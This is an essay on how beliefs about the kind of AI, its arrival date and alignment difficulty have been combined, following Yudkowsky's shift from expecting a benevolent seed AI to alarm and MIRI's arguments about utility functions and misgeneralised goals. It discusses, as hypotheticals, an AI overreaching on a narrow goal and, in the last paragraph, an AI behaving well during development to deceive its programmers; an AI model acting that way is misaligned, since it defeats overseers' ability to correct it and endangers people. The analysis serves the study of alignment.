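# How expectations about the kind of AI, its arrival date and the difficulty of aligning it have been combined since the 1990s

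## What kind of AI, how soon, and how hard to align

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Writers worried about the dangers of AGI long before anyone had a plausible way to build it, and their worries have always depended on what kind of system it will be, when it will arrive, and how hard it will be to make it do what people want.

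The kind of AI is its paradigm, the general method by which people build it. Hand-designed reasoning is one paradigm, and deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, is another. A future paradigm could be a method nobody has invented yet. An arrival date, or "timeline", is the date by which someone expects AI to match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make an advanced AI pursue what its makers intend, regardless of how much time people have to do it.

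Since the 1990s, people have tended to combine particular answers to three questions: what kind of AI will be built, how soon, and how hard it will be to align. Outsiders often assume, for instance, that anyone who expects AGI soon must also think alignment is very hard. When a person or group holds two answers together, the pairing may rest on an argument or only on the views of the people around them. To tell which, one needs to know how an answer to one question could be a reason for or against an answer to another.

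### Alignment difficulty and p(doom)

A fourth quantity, p(doom), makes these three harder to separate. The term is slang for a person's overall probability of catastrophe from AI. Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include any permanent loss of control over the future. Under every definition, p(doom) depends on much more than the difficulty of alignment.

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) defines difficulty as "the degree of complexity and effort required" to bring an AI's behaviour, objectives and decisions into line with human values, well enough to reduce the danger from unaligned AI. Martin refined an informal scale by Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who had compared alignment with projects ranging from building a steam engine to settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Martin's version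 has ten levels, ranked by the techniques that would be enough. At level 1, a powerful AI behaves sensibly without special effort. At level 2, it is enough to have people rate the model's answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. At level 5, researchers need help from AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and at level 9 they would have to abandon deep learning. At level 10, alignment is impossible. Martin adds in a footnote that the scale measures the difficulty of technical alignment, not the overall difficulty of surviving advanced AI.

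Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) likewise treats the difficulty of alignment as a spectrum from very easy to impossible, and divides it into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. It gives no dates for these scenarios. Elsewhere in the essay, the company bases its expectation that very large effects might begin within a decade on separate grounds, mainly the growth in computing power.

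p(doom) depends on how hard alignment is and on whether people do the work and use the result. Having less time raises the risk without making the problem itself harder. Politics and competition also affect the risk. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), the sequel to Martin's scale, separates out the "deployment problem", the question of whether people will use aligned systems to reduce the danger. If companies under commercial pressure knowingly hand decisions to an AI with crude goals, the article counts that as a failure of competition and leaves it off the scale.

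Much apparent disagreement about alignment comes from people answering different questions. According to a reader's comment on the essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, optimists often ask whether people *could* solve alignment, and pessimists whether they *will*. One person can be fairly optimistic about the first question and pessimistic about the second. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* rates the problem as less hard than its author previously thought, mainly because of the properties of language models (AI systems that learn by predicting text). But it guesses that the work is only 10% to 20% done and, given when superhuman AI seems likely to arrive, doubts that the field is on track to finish. It proposes more than doubling the field's rate of growth and, if possible, gaining more time.

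Martin's definition of alignment difficulty depends partly on the surrounding world, though not on the date AI arrives. It requires alignment "well enough" to reduce the danger from other AI systems, and how much is enough depends on how capable an aligned AI has to be to help. Some researchers think it need only be able to automate alignment research, while others think it must do something far more drastic. The 2024 sequel observes that views on difficulty and on the capability needed go together. People who think alignment is hard also worry more that somebody else will release a misaligned system, so they think an aligned one must be more powerful to make a difference, which in turn makes it harder to align.

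### Three ways the answers can be linked

People's views about which methods will produce AGI affect when they expect it to arrive. If present methods are enough, AGI needs more chips, more data and better engineering, all of which people can project forward. Anthropic reasoned this way in 2023, citing about tenfold yearly growth in the computation going into the largest models and "scaling laws", which relate a model's size and training data to its performance and so made the gains predictable. If AGI depends on an idea nobody has had, nobody can project its arrival from a trend. People who believe this usually expect AGI later, though the belief doesn't strictly require a later date.

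The arrival date can also be evidence about the kind of AI. If AGI arrived next year, that would be good evidence that current methods had sufficed, because researchers would have had so little time to replace them. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses this reasoning. It compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It holds that superhuman AI is especially likely to come from the current paradigm on the 2027 timeline, while the 2035 timeline could include a slump in the field after current methods reach their limits. The connection is only probable, because today's systems might help researchers find a new paradigm quickly.

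The AI paradigm also affects how difficult alignment is. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* gives the example of Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback that another AI gives according to written principles. This technique might be enough for a language model but fail for an equally capable agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Forethought offers a reason. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a good understanding of human values that later training can build on. A system that had learned from scratch to win at a strategy game such as Starcraft would give its trainers much less to work with. Forethought says only that the current paradigm "might be unusually safe".

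In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects AGI to come from a "brain-like" method, not yet invented, that gets all its competence from reinforcement learning. He argues that language models behave decently mostly because they imitate people, and people who behave decently in writing are seldom hiding a plot. A brain-like AI would learn facts about people by watching them, but would not come to want to behave as they do. Unless its makers found a way to design a reward that made it kind, it would treat people as one more mechanism to manipulate. Nobody has built such an AI, so his comparison rests on reasoning about how each kind of training works.

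For Byrnes, a new paradigm means a harder problem. Others think deep learning is the harder paradigm to align. Level 9 on Martin's scale is the view that no modification will make deep-learning systems safe, so any hope lies in a fundamentally different method. People can also agree about the paradigm but disagree about how hard it is to align. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano coined "prosaic AGI" for AGI that comes from scaling known methods. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he expects AI that resembles current systems to be easier to align than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does. MIRI, founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, is one of the oldest organisations in the field.

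The arrival date affects only how much preparation is possible. Forethought counts eight to eighteen extra years of science, mathematics and philosophy if AGI comes in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027. It also estimates that the effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement that supplies much of the money and staff for this research, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, the community's resources would grow roughly two- to sixfold in eight years and 5.5- to 55-fold in eighteen. The upper figure is too uncertain to rely on, and Forethought itself acknowledges that the movement could fizzle out or drift from its values.

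Difficulty here means the total work that alignment requires, including research already done, so it does not depend on the date. Eighteen years of research would make alignment easier in the everyday sense, because someone who starts in 2045 will have less left to do. But if difficulty meant only the remaining work, it would change depending on when one measured it.

### An example with invented numbers

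Because of these links, an arrival date can be indirect evidence of how hard alignment will be. If the kind of AI influences both, each is evidence about the other, just as umbrellas and wet pavements go together because of rain. The numbers below are made up and only illustrate how this works.

Let AGI arrive either "early" or "late". Suppose that 90% of early arrivals use current methods, and that only 30% of late ones do. Suppose also that alignment is hard with probability 0.3 under current methods and 0.8 under a new one. Once we know the paradigm, let the date make no further difference to the difficulty. Then:

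- for early arrival, the probability of "hard" is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35;
- for late arrival, it is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65.

Someone with these beliefs should worry more about alignment if AI arrives late, because late arrival makes it more likely that AI will be built in the paradigm they think is harder to align. The delay itself does not make alignment harder.

If the two difficulties are swapped, so that current methods are harder, with a probability of 0.8, and a new method has 0.3, the same calculation gives 0.75 for early arrival and 0.45 for late arrival. If both paradigms have a probability of 0.6, the result is 0.6 whatever the arrival date.

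| Who thinks what (invented figures) | "Hard", given early arrival | "Hard", given late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| New methods harder (0.3 current, 0.8 new) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Current methods harder (0.8 current, 0.3 new) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Both equally hard (0.6 and 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The gap between the two columns is always a product:

P(hard, given early) − P(hard, given late) = (0.9 − 0.3) × (P(hard, given current methods) − P(hard, given a new method)).

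The arrival date is no evidence about difficulty for someone who thinks the paradigms are equally hard to align, or who thinks early and late arrivals are equally likely to use current methods. Otherwise, whether a short timeline suggests easier or harder alignment depends on which paradigm the person thinks is harder. So two people can accept the same facts about dates and paradigms and still draw opposite conclusions from a short timeline, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

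The example also works in reverse, from the difficulty of alignment to the arrival date. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely at first. Someone who thinks AI built with new methods would be harder to align, and who then learns that alignment is hard, should lower the chance of early arrival from 0.5 to 0.35. If the two difficulties were swapped, learning the same thing should raise it to 0.625.

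P(doom) also depends directly on how much time there is to prepare. Suppose that researchers always solve an easy alignment problem, and solve a hard one in time with probability 0.2 if AGI comes early and 0.6 if it comes late. For someone who thinks new methods are harder to align, the probability that alignment is hard is 0.35 for early arrival and 0.65 for late. The probability of failure is then 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 for early arrival and 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26 for late, so early arrival is slightly more dangerous even though alignment is less likely to be hard. For someone who thinks current methods are harder to align, both effects make early arrival more dangerous, and the probabilities of failure are 0.60 and 0.18. Knowing that someone thinks short timelines are more dangerous therefore tells us rather little about how hard they think alignment is.

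The example leaves out at least one factor that may matter, the speed of takeoff from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. Forethought expects late arrival and slow takeoff to go together, since both would follow if each step up in intelligence were difficult and expensive. Speed also matters in Martin's scale, where dangerous behaviour at level 8 emerges too quickly for experiments to be useful. If this is right, the difficulty of each step is a second common cause, and it makes late arrival a sign of easier alignment. Someone who accepts this could think that AI built with new methods would be harder to align and still learn almost nothing about the difficulty of alignment from the arrival date, because the two effects cancel.

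### Whose views the record contains

Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspected that many people start with an overall feeling of doom and let it determine their answer to every particular question. He listed nine such questions, including how long until AGI, how abrupt the takeoff, and how hard it is to teach an AI a value system. He urged people to answer them one at a time and only then combine the answers into a p(doom). He thought some pairs of answers should correlate, but that it would be surprising if all of them did. He offered his suspicion as a vague impression because the survey he had covered machine-learning researchers in general, not people who work on AI safety.

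The written record has the opposite bias, because most of the people who have published reasoned answers to all three questions belong to a small circle: MIRI and its critics, the staff of a few AI companies and nonprofits, and regular contributors to discussion sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They read and reply to one another and sometimes change their minds in public, so readers can trace how they combined their views over nearly three decades. The much larger number of AI researchers who never wrote on the subject may have combined their views quite differently.

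## 1996–2003: self-improving AI expected soon, first with confidence, then with alarm

In work published by his early twenties, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who helped found MIRI, expected a self-improving AI within about twenty years. At first he expected it to be good without anyone having to make it so. By the end of 2002 he had decided that the AI he had been planning would have wiped out humanity.

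### How a seed AI would work

A seed AI is a small initial program that rewrites and improves itself until it surpasses people. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) laid out a way to build one. He used "Singularity", a term he shared with the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He thought the best existing example of a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that applied rules of thumb to problems and modified those rules.

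The Plan began with volunteers around the world writing a new programming language and an open-source AI architecture, which companies would adopt because they made software cheaper to write. Programmers would add modules that each let the AI notice and act on simple facts about one field. Yudkowsky considered source code the natural field for such an AI. People have a visual cortex but no part of the brain for reading programs, so a module for code would give a machine an advantage. After some years the AI would understand programs well enough to translate them between any two forms, including the machine code in which it ran, and could then optimise itself.

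Yudkowsky doubted that this would be enough. He expected such an AI to become very efficient and perhaps pick up some new tricks, but not to do scientific research. So in the last stage, its builders would give it the goal of thinking better and explain its whole design to it, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the architecture, in a form it could manipulate. Once it could judge designs for a mind, each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

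Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass through human level quickly. Evolution may have hit plateaus on the way to human intelligence, but smarter brains did not make evolution better at designing brains. A smarter AI would be better at programming itself, so he saw no particular reason for it to stall at human level. He supported this by noting that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, which is an analogy, not a measurement. The argument also depends on each gain making the next one easy enough to find, and he called his confidence on this point partly a hope and partly a guess. If the AI did stall at human level, his group would have to announce it and "hope for the best".

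The Plan called for a whole industry, but Yudkowsky soon dropped that part. In a note he added after founding the institute in July 2000, he wrote that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, because he now understood the problem better and it might take fewer resources. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky 2001), a message to a mailing list, described the work in more detail. The early milestones were modest. The AI's parts would first have to work separately, then together produce one "choreographed" thought that the programmers had planned in advance but that ran on general machinery. Later the AI would form its own symbol for "three billiard balls", then one for "three", and eventually one for "number". He guessed that the programmers could teach it to play tic-tac-toe at some point along the way.

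The three stages came on top of these milestones:

- In stage one the AI reaches for general intelligence, while simple heuristics improve other heuristics in the background, as in Eurisko.
- In stage two it uses its general intelligence to understand and redesign itself, and rewrites itself in machine code of its own making.
- In stage three its skills, especially in design, rise to human level, or it gets more hardware, until it goes beyond people. The remaining work looks more like teaching than programming.

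Yudkowsky gave the name "hard takeoff" to the start of a climb in self-improvement that requires no significant further human input and doesn't stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. He stressed that this need not happen as soon as the AI starts to modify its own code. His best guess was that it would come after the AI had humanlike intelligence but well before it was as capable as a person. To be safe, though, he wanted people to assume that it could begin in stage two or even stage one. He wrote that he knew how to build many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff but didn't know whether they were necessary. The programmers would therefore have to finish making the AI benevolent before the takeoff began, without knowing when that would be.

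All this rests on the idea that people have to design a mind part by part. Yudkowsky (2002) defended that idea at length in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He blamed the failures of AI research on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind intelligence. He described intelligence as a system of many specialised parts that depend on one another, with five levels of organisation: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He thought researchers had mistaken standalone tools, including neural networks, for the whole system. He accepted that neural networks could learn any problem simple enough for the available computing power, but he did not count that as general intelligence. He wrote that the early claim that they shared the brain's parallel architecture should have been a claim about an earthworm's brain at most.

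The same paper explains why a small team might succeed at such a large task. Evolution can't plan ahead, so a trait that needs several parts can arise only if each part was already useful for some other reason. Human designers can add several parts at once. They could start with a primitive but complete mind and use what little intelligence it had to help build the rest.

### Why he could expect it so early

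Most people who predicted dates for human-level AI or the Singularity in the 1990s reasoned from hardware. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk, recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he still stood by those dates. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* describes the 1993 argument as largely an extrapolation of hardware. The popular book *The Spike* explains that if computers a hundred or a thousand times better than those of the day could mimic the brain, human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2030. People who thought the brain processes information at the level of single cells credited it with a million times as much power and expected AI later.

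The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar calculation. He used the retina, whose computations scientists understood best, to estimate that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second, which pointed to human-level AI around 2010. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil generalized Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, into a "law of accelerating returns". According to Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, he dated the Singularity to 2045.

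Even large errors in estimating the brain's computing power have a limited effect on forecasts like these. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, underestimating the brain's a thousandfold makes the forecast about fifteen years too early, and underestimating it a millionfold makes the forecast about thirty years too early. A small group of researchers can do very little to change the arrival date, because it depends on the chip industry.

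Yudkowsky also started from hardware. AI Impacts lists a 1996 essay in which he dated the Singularity to 2021, using a hardware trend and a simple model of machines designing better machines. In September 1999 he explained on a mailing list that his current figure of 2020 was a "Current Rate No Singularity" date, his term for when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace. He kept that figure for AI in the Plan.

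He then argued that AI didn't have to wait for the trend, because a seed AI needed a great deal of original design and programming, which money and talent could speed up. By contrast, he expected uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, in 2040 and thought it nearly impossible to speed up enough to matter. He also thought insight could make up for missing hardware. The Plan includes a fallback "brute-force" seed AI that would run on extremely fast computers and use wider searches in place of intelligence. Yudkowsky hoped a better design might run on the computers in the institute's basement, or on supercomputers rented for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If neither was powerful enough, the group would keep researching and wait for better machines.

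Yudkowsky announced the Plan on 1 January 2000 with a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon". In the Plan he called 2005 preferable and 2010 "not the most likely date". He chose 2010 because he feared nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom, and the weapons people could make with it. He gave nanotechnology at least even odds of arriving by 2010, and believed that a nanotechnological war could kill everyone and that a superintelligent AI could prevent this if it arrived first. His schedule allowed four years to attract a large body of users and six for everything else, though he warned that his development times were wild guesses and more likely to grow than to shrink. In October 1999 he had described a timeline he hoped for, in which the institute would test an AI in July 2007.

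Yudkowsky's target of 2010 therefore came from a deadline, and he believed someone could meet it because he was confident in his own ideas. People who think AI depends on missing ideas usually expect it later. Yudkowsky expected it earlier because he thought he already had many of those ideas. Someone who agreed that people must design a mind part by part, but thought the central ideas were still missing, would have had no reason to accept his date.

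### Confidence that superintelligence would be good

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of essays about his younger self. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls meeting the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and deciding at once to spend his life creating one. When somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he dismissed the question as denial. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee, so superintelligence would imply "supermorality".

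By 1997 he had turned this intuition into an argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*:

1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth the same, so that possibility makes no difference to any choice.
2. People should therefore act as though life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
3. After thousands of years of argument people still haven't found it, so they should build a superintelligence to find it for them.
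4. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence would kill everyone must think either that this would be right, or that nothing is right, in which case there is no reason not to build it.

The older Yudkowsky finds many faults in this, mainly the assumption that rightness is a kind of force, so that any mind that worked out what was right would have to do it. Without that assumption, a superintelligence could know exactly what people mean by "right" and not care about it.

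Yudkowsky wrote these essays from memory, and he is eager to find fault with his younger self. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he isn't sure of the order of events, or even the year. But what he wrote in 2000 supports his account. In the Plan he doubted that it mattered whether a mind had started out as "a baby human or a baby AI", and he said that the danger of nanotechnology left no room to be picky about the kind of Singularity. He did want a safe system of goals in place before the AI could rewrite itself, but the catastrophe he was trying to prevent was a war with nanoweapons.

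His optimism about AI was one of his reasons for hurrying. If any superintelligence would be good, and people might soon destroy themselves, the fastest project was also the safest. The Plan also cites the 150,000 deaths a day that a Singularity would end. Such optimism can persuade someone to aim for an early date, though it does not make AI arrive any sooner.

Other people expected AI just as soon without sharing Yudkowsky's optimism, so an early date did not by itself make people hopeful. Vinge, whose dates overlapped with Yudkowsky's, described the change in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* as a possible "exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

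### From one doubt to alarm

The first doubt came in 2000 and had little to do with danger. Yudkowsky believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right, so nobody had a real reason to oppose it. Then, as he tells it in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life had no meaning, and would therefore have a reason to back a rival project. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was probably one of them. Yudkowsky, a perfectionist, wanted to fix this gap in his argument, so he asked how a programmer could give an AI a fallback morality in case it did not find one by logic. He says this was the first time he had thought technically about putting morality into a machine.

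The work led to *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which describes the design features an AI would need to be benevolent, or "Friendly", and examines how AI psychology is likely to differ from human psychology. Yudkowsky now thought that people have to design benevolence. Yet in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he says that in 2001 he still considered Friendly AI a contingency plan for the unlikely case that his old view was wrong. He could raise his estimate of that chance to 10%, and then to 20%, without changing what he did. He gave up the open-source project but was in just as much of a hurry, and still meant to start programming as soon as the money arrived.

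He dates the decisive change to late 2002 and says it came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect with no mind behind it made one particular outcome happen. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the effect gave him a third case. He now called all three optimisation processes, which squeeze the future "into a narrow region of the possible".

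This mattered because people who imagine an AI with goals easily imagine that it might also reflect on them, find them foolish, or realise that its programmers had meant something else. They don't expect that of a physical process. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that predicts the results of possible actions, joined to a utility function that scores those results. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer towards a different future, and nothing in the machinery favoured a good one. Until then he had not been sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

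He then asked what his 1997 design would have done, so far as it was coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that it would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use, and destroyed humanity along the way for no purpose. He had run no experiment and learned nothing new about machines. The argument was persuasive to the extent that a real AI would resemble his picture of a predictive model joined to a separate utility function, which researchers still dispute.

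Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, says he then made himself admit that he was not ready to write code. He had always known that he might be making a mistake, but he had never really believed that a mistake could kill everyone. He now refused to proceed until he knew it was safe, even if other projects overtook him. In a message of December 2004, well before he wrote these essays, he had already called his former belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligence a mistake.

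### What the change left in place

Yudkowsky had reversed his view of how difficult alignment would be, but he still expected people to design a mind that improves itself. His new argument does not depend on that expectation, because it applies to any system that searches effectively for ways to reach a goal, however people build it. Expecting seed AI did add to his alarm, because nobody would have a chance to correct a mistake in the goals after a hard takeoff. Someone who expected a slow takeoff could accept everything he said about utility functions and still hope to fix mistakes as they appeared.

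His new view of the difficulty changed which methods he thought people should use. Before 2000 he had welcomed anything that might work, including evolutionary programming and loose collections of heuristics. Afterwards he tried to persuade another would-be builder that no fitness score for an evolutionary algorithm would make an AI Friendly. In a 2008 comment under his essay on his own folly, he wrote that "Do the right thing" is "not a module, it is the AI". He meant that people could not build an intelligent machine first and add the values later, so he ruled out many ways of building one from the start. He then looked for methods whose results he could understand in advance, which led to MIRI's later research on formal models.

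Yudkowsky's dates hardly moved while his doubts were growing. In January 2001 he put the Singularity between 2008 and 2025, according to a correspondent who had searched the list's archive. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, from early 2001, a correspondent teases someone, apparently Yudkowsky, that his date has moved from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. The reply is that the range still runs to 2020, but that 2025 now seems "ridiculously far" beyond the expected point. *Re: When Singularity?* (Yudkowsky 2002) gives a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later recalled that the narrower range had been his real guess, and that he had moved both ends outwards until an earlier or later Singularity seemed unlikely.

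Between 2000 and early 2002 he went from assuming that a superintelligence would be good to planning for the possibility that it wouldn't, while his predicted dates for its arrival stayed about the same or moved slightly earlier. This suggests that he judged the date and the difficulty separately. The evidence is weaker for the larger change in his views, which came after his January 2002 estimate. He still felt that time was short on 9 December 2002, when he explained his choice to work on AI and not on enhancing human intelligence by writing that "Moore's Law goes on ticking". A commenter who quoted the line in 2008 couldn't tell whether he had written it before or after he changed his mind.

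Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in a comment on the same essay that slower, more careful work would delay Yudkowsky's project but nobody else's. He expected that making AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race and have no influence on the outcome. Yudkowsky replied that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had already worked out, and that those problems looked like "automatic killers". He thought a researcher had to forget about rivals and time pressure to see what the problem required.

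## 2003–2015: pessimism built on formal models of agents

After refusing to write an AI he did not understand, Yudkowsky set out to explain why everyone else should refuse too. Over the next decade he and his colleagues at MIRI built a general argument that alignment is hard and drew conclusions from it about how people should build AI. They also grew less confident about when AI would arrive.

Yudkowsky (2006) gave much of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He did not set it out as a list, but its steps are roughly these:

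1. An AI's goals do not follow from its intelligence, so a very capable AI could pursue almost anything.
2. What people value is too complicated to state in a few rules or to convey with a set of examples.
3. An AI that searches widely for ways to reach a goal will find the places where the goal differs from what people meant.
4. An AI that rewrites itself has to keep its goals intact through every rewrite.
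5. If its abilities jump suddenly, its makers may get no second chance to correct a mistake.

### Why intelligence does not settle an AI's goals

Yudkowsky coined the phrase "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the mistake of inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect one. People make the same mistake when they oppose AI because it could wipe out humanity, or support it because it could cure diseases, without considering whether it would be motivated to do so.

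Yudkowsky traced the mistake to human evolution. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population has each gene, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only when nearly everyone in the species shares it. As a result, human minds are nearly identical in basic design, and people can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place. This habit misleads them about AI because the range of possible minds is much wider than the human range, and he thought any two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

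This argument is about which minds are possible. It gives little evidence of how likely a dangerous one is, because builders don't pick minds at random from the whole range, and their methods determine which part of it they reach. Yudkowsky thought a good outcome was possible, and pointed out that people are minds too and some of them are nice. But he thought builders could pick out a safe design only if they understood it well enough to know what it would do.

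### Why examples may not convey human values

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Builders would then make human happiness, as these machines recognised it, the basic value of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, and that no person would mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy human being.

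Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008), which tells how researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks for the US Army, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky had come across several versions of this story but never found an original source, so it counts as a parable and not as evidence. His point, which doesn't depend on the story, is that good results on one set of examples give no statistical guarantee of good results on examples from different circumstances.

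He backed this up with a calculation. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" classifies each image as yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining concepts. A learner with no preference among concepts would need a label for every possible image before it could settle on a concept. Any real learner therefore has an "inductive bias", a tendency to favour some concepts over others that fit the same examples.

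Suppose an AI learns "smile" from three photographs of smiling people, and "not a smile" from some frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. "Human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile, including a molecular smiley face" both fit these examples perfectly, and the AI's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Which one is correct depends on what people want, and the photographs do not contain that information. Yudkowsky thought people use everything else they care about to decide what counts as a smile, usually without noticing. New technology also creates cases that nobody has had to think about. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether turning off a patient's life support is murder, because life support did not exist then.

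Hibbard revised his proposal in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky expected an AI built this way to make huge numbers of things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. Yudkowsky described the task as communicating the boundary of a word such as "good" to a machine.

The calculation proves that every learner needs a bias, but not that an AI's bias would differ from a person's in ways that matter. Children learn what a smile is from far fewer than 2^65,536 examples, so some learners do have the right bias. Finding out whether an artificial learner would have it too required experiments, and in 2008 nobody had a learning system general enough to run them on.

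### What a strong search does with a flawed goal

From late 2002 on, Yudkowsky pictured an AI as a predictive model joined to a utility function. He used this picture for any advanced AI, however people build it. His reason, given in a Stanford talk transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), was that an agent whose choices don't fit some utility function will waste resources in ways an observer can see.

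Yudkowsky illustrated this with two choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the first one preceded by a coin flip that must come up heads, halving 100% to 50% and 90% to 45%. Before the flip, someone with both preferences will pay a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin comes up heads, they will pay another penny to switch back, and will have spent two cents for nothing. He expected advanced AI systems to have lost most such inconsistent preferences, so that they would behave as if they had a utility function.

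Describing AI in terms of utility functions lets a theorist discuss it without knowing what kind will be built, but it rules out very little behavior. A utility function can score anything, including how politely an AI behaves or whether it follows instructions. An AI that chooses consistently will try to reshape the world only if its utility function depends on the state of the world and it is good at changing that state.

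The danger appears once those conditions hold. Yudkowsky imagined a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The score leaves out other things people care about, such as whether the workshop floods or anyone dies. If the robot could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, the omission would do no harm, because filling it would be best both by the robot's score and by what people care about. A more capable robot has more options. It can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, so it can always raise its expected score slightly by pouring in more water.

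An obvious fix is to subtract points for the robot's impact on the world, but two ways of defining impact work for a simple robot and fail for a cleverer one. If impact means the number of things an action affects, the penalty stops working when the robot discovers gravity, because moving anything slightly affects everything else. If impact means the difference from a world in which the robot did nothing, a robot that cures someone's cancer might make sure the patient dies anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged.

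The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems in general would tend towards certain potentially dangerous behaviours. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged his argument much better as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. They also thought it worked very well as a simplified model for making other predictions. The same seems true of the cauldron example, which shows how a sufficiently powerful search goes wrong but not that a particular AI will search in that way.

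### Keeping goals, and getting only one chance

People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint in its own code. He thought this repeated the cheesecake mistake, because an AI that can change its goals still needs a motive to do so, and its present goals usually give it a motive not to. In the Stanford talk he gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people because he does not want people to be murdered.

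An AI could still change its goals by accident. Yudkowsky compared this problem with chip design, where engineers cannot patch a fault among 155 million transistors after the chip has shipped. They choose the main steps of a proof that the chip works, a program fills in the details, and a simple checker verifies every line. He suggested that an AI might combine invention and verification in the same way, and so rewrite itself many times without losing its goals. Nobody knew how to build such an AI, and he offered the idea only as a reason not to call the problem hopeless.

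An AI that keeps its goals stable is a good thing only if the goals are right, and its makers might not find out in time that they are wrong. While an AI built to produce smiles is weaker than its programmers, it can get smiles only by pleasing them, so it behaves just as it would with a well-specified goal. A commenter on *Magical Categories* raised the worse possibility that the AI would behave well during development mainly to deceive the programmers. It would have reason to do this if it valued smiles by their number and understood that the few it could earn early on hardly mattered beside the vast number it could make later.

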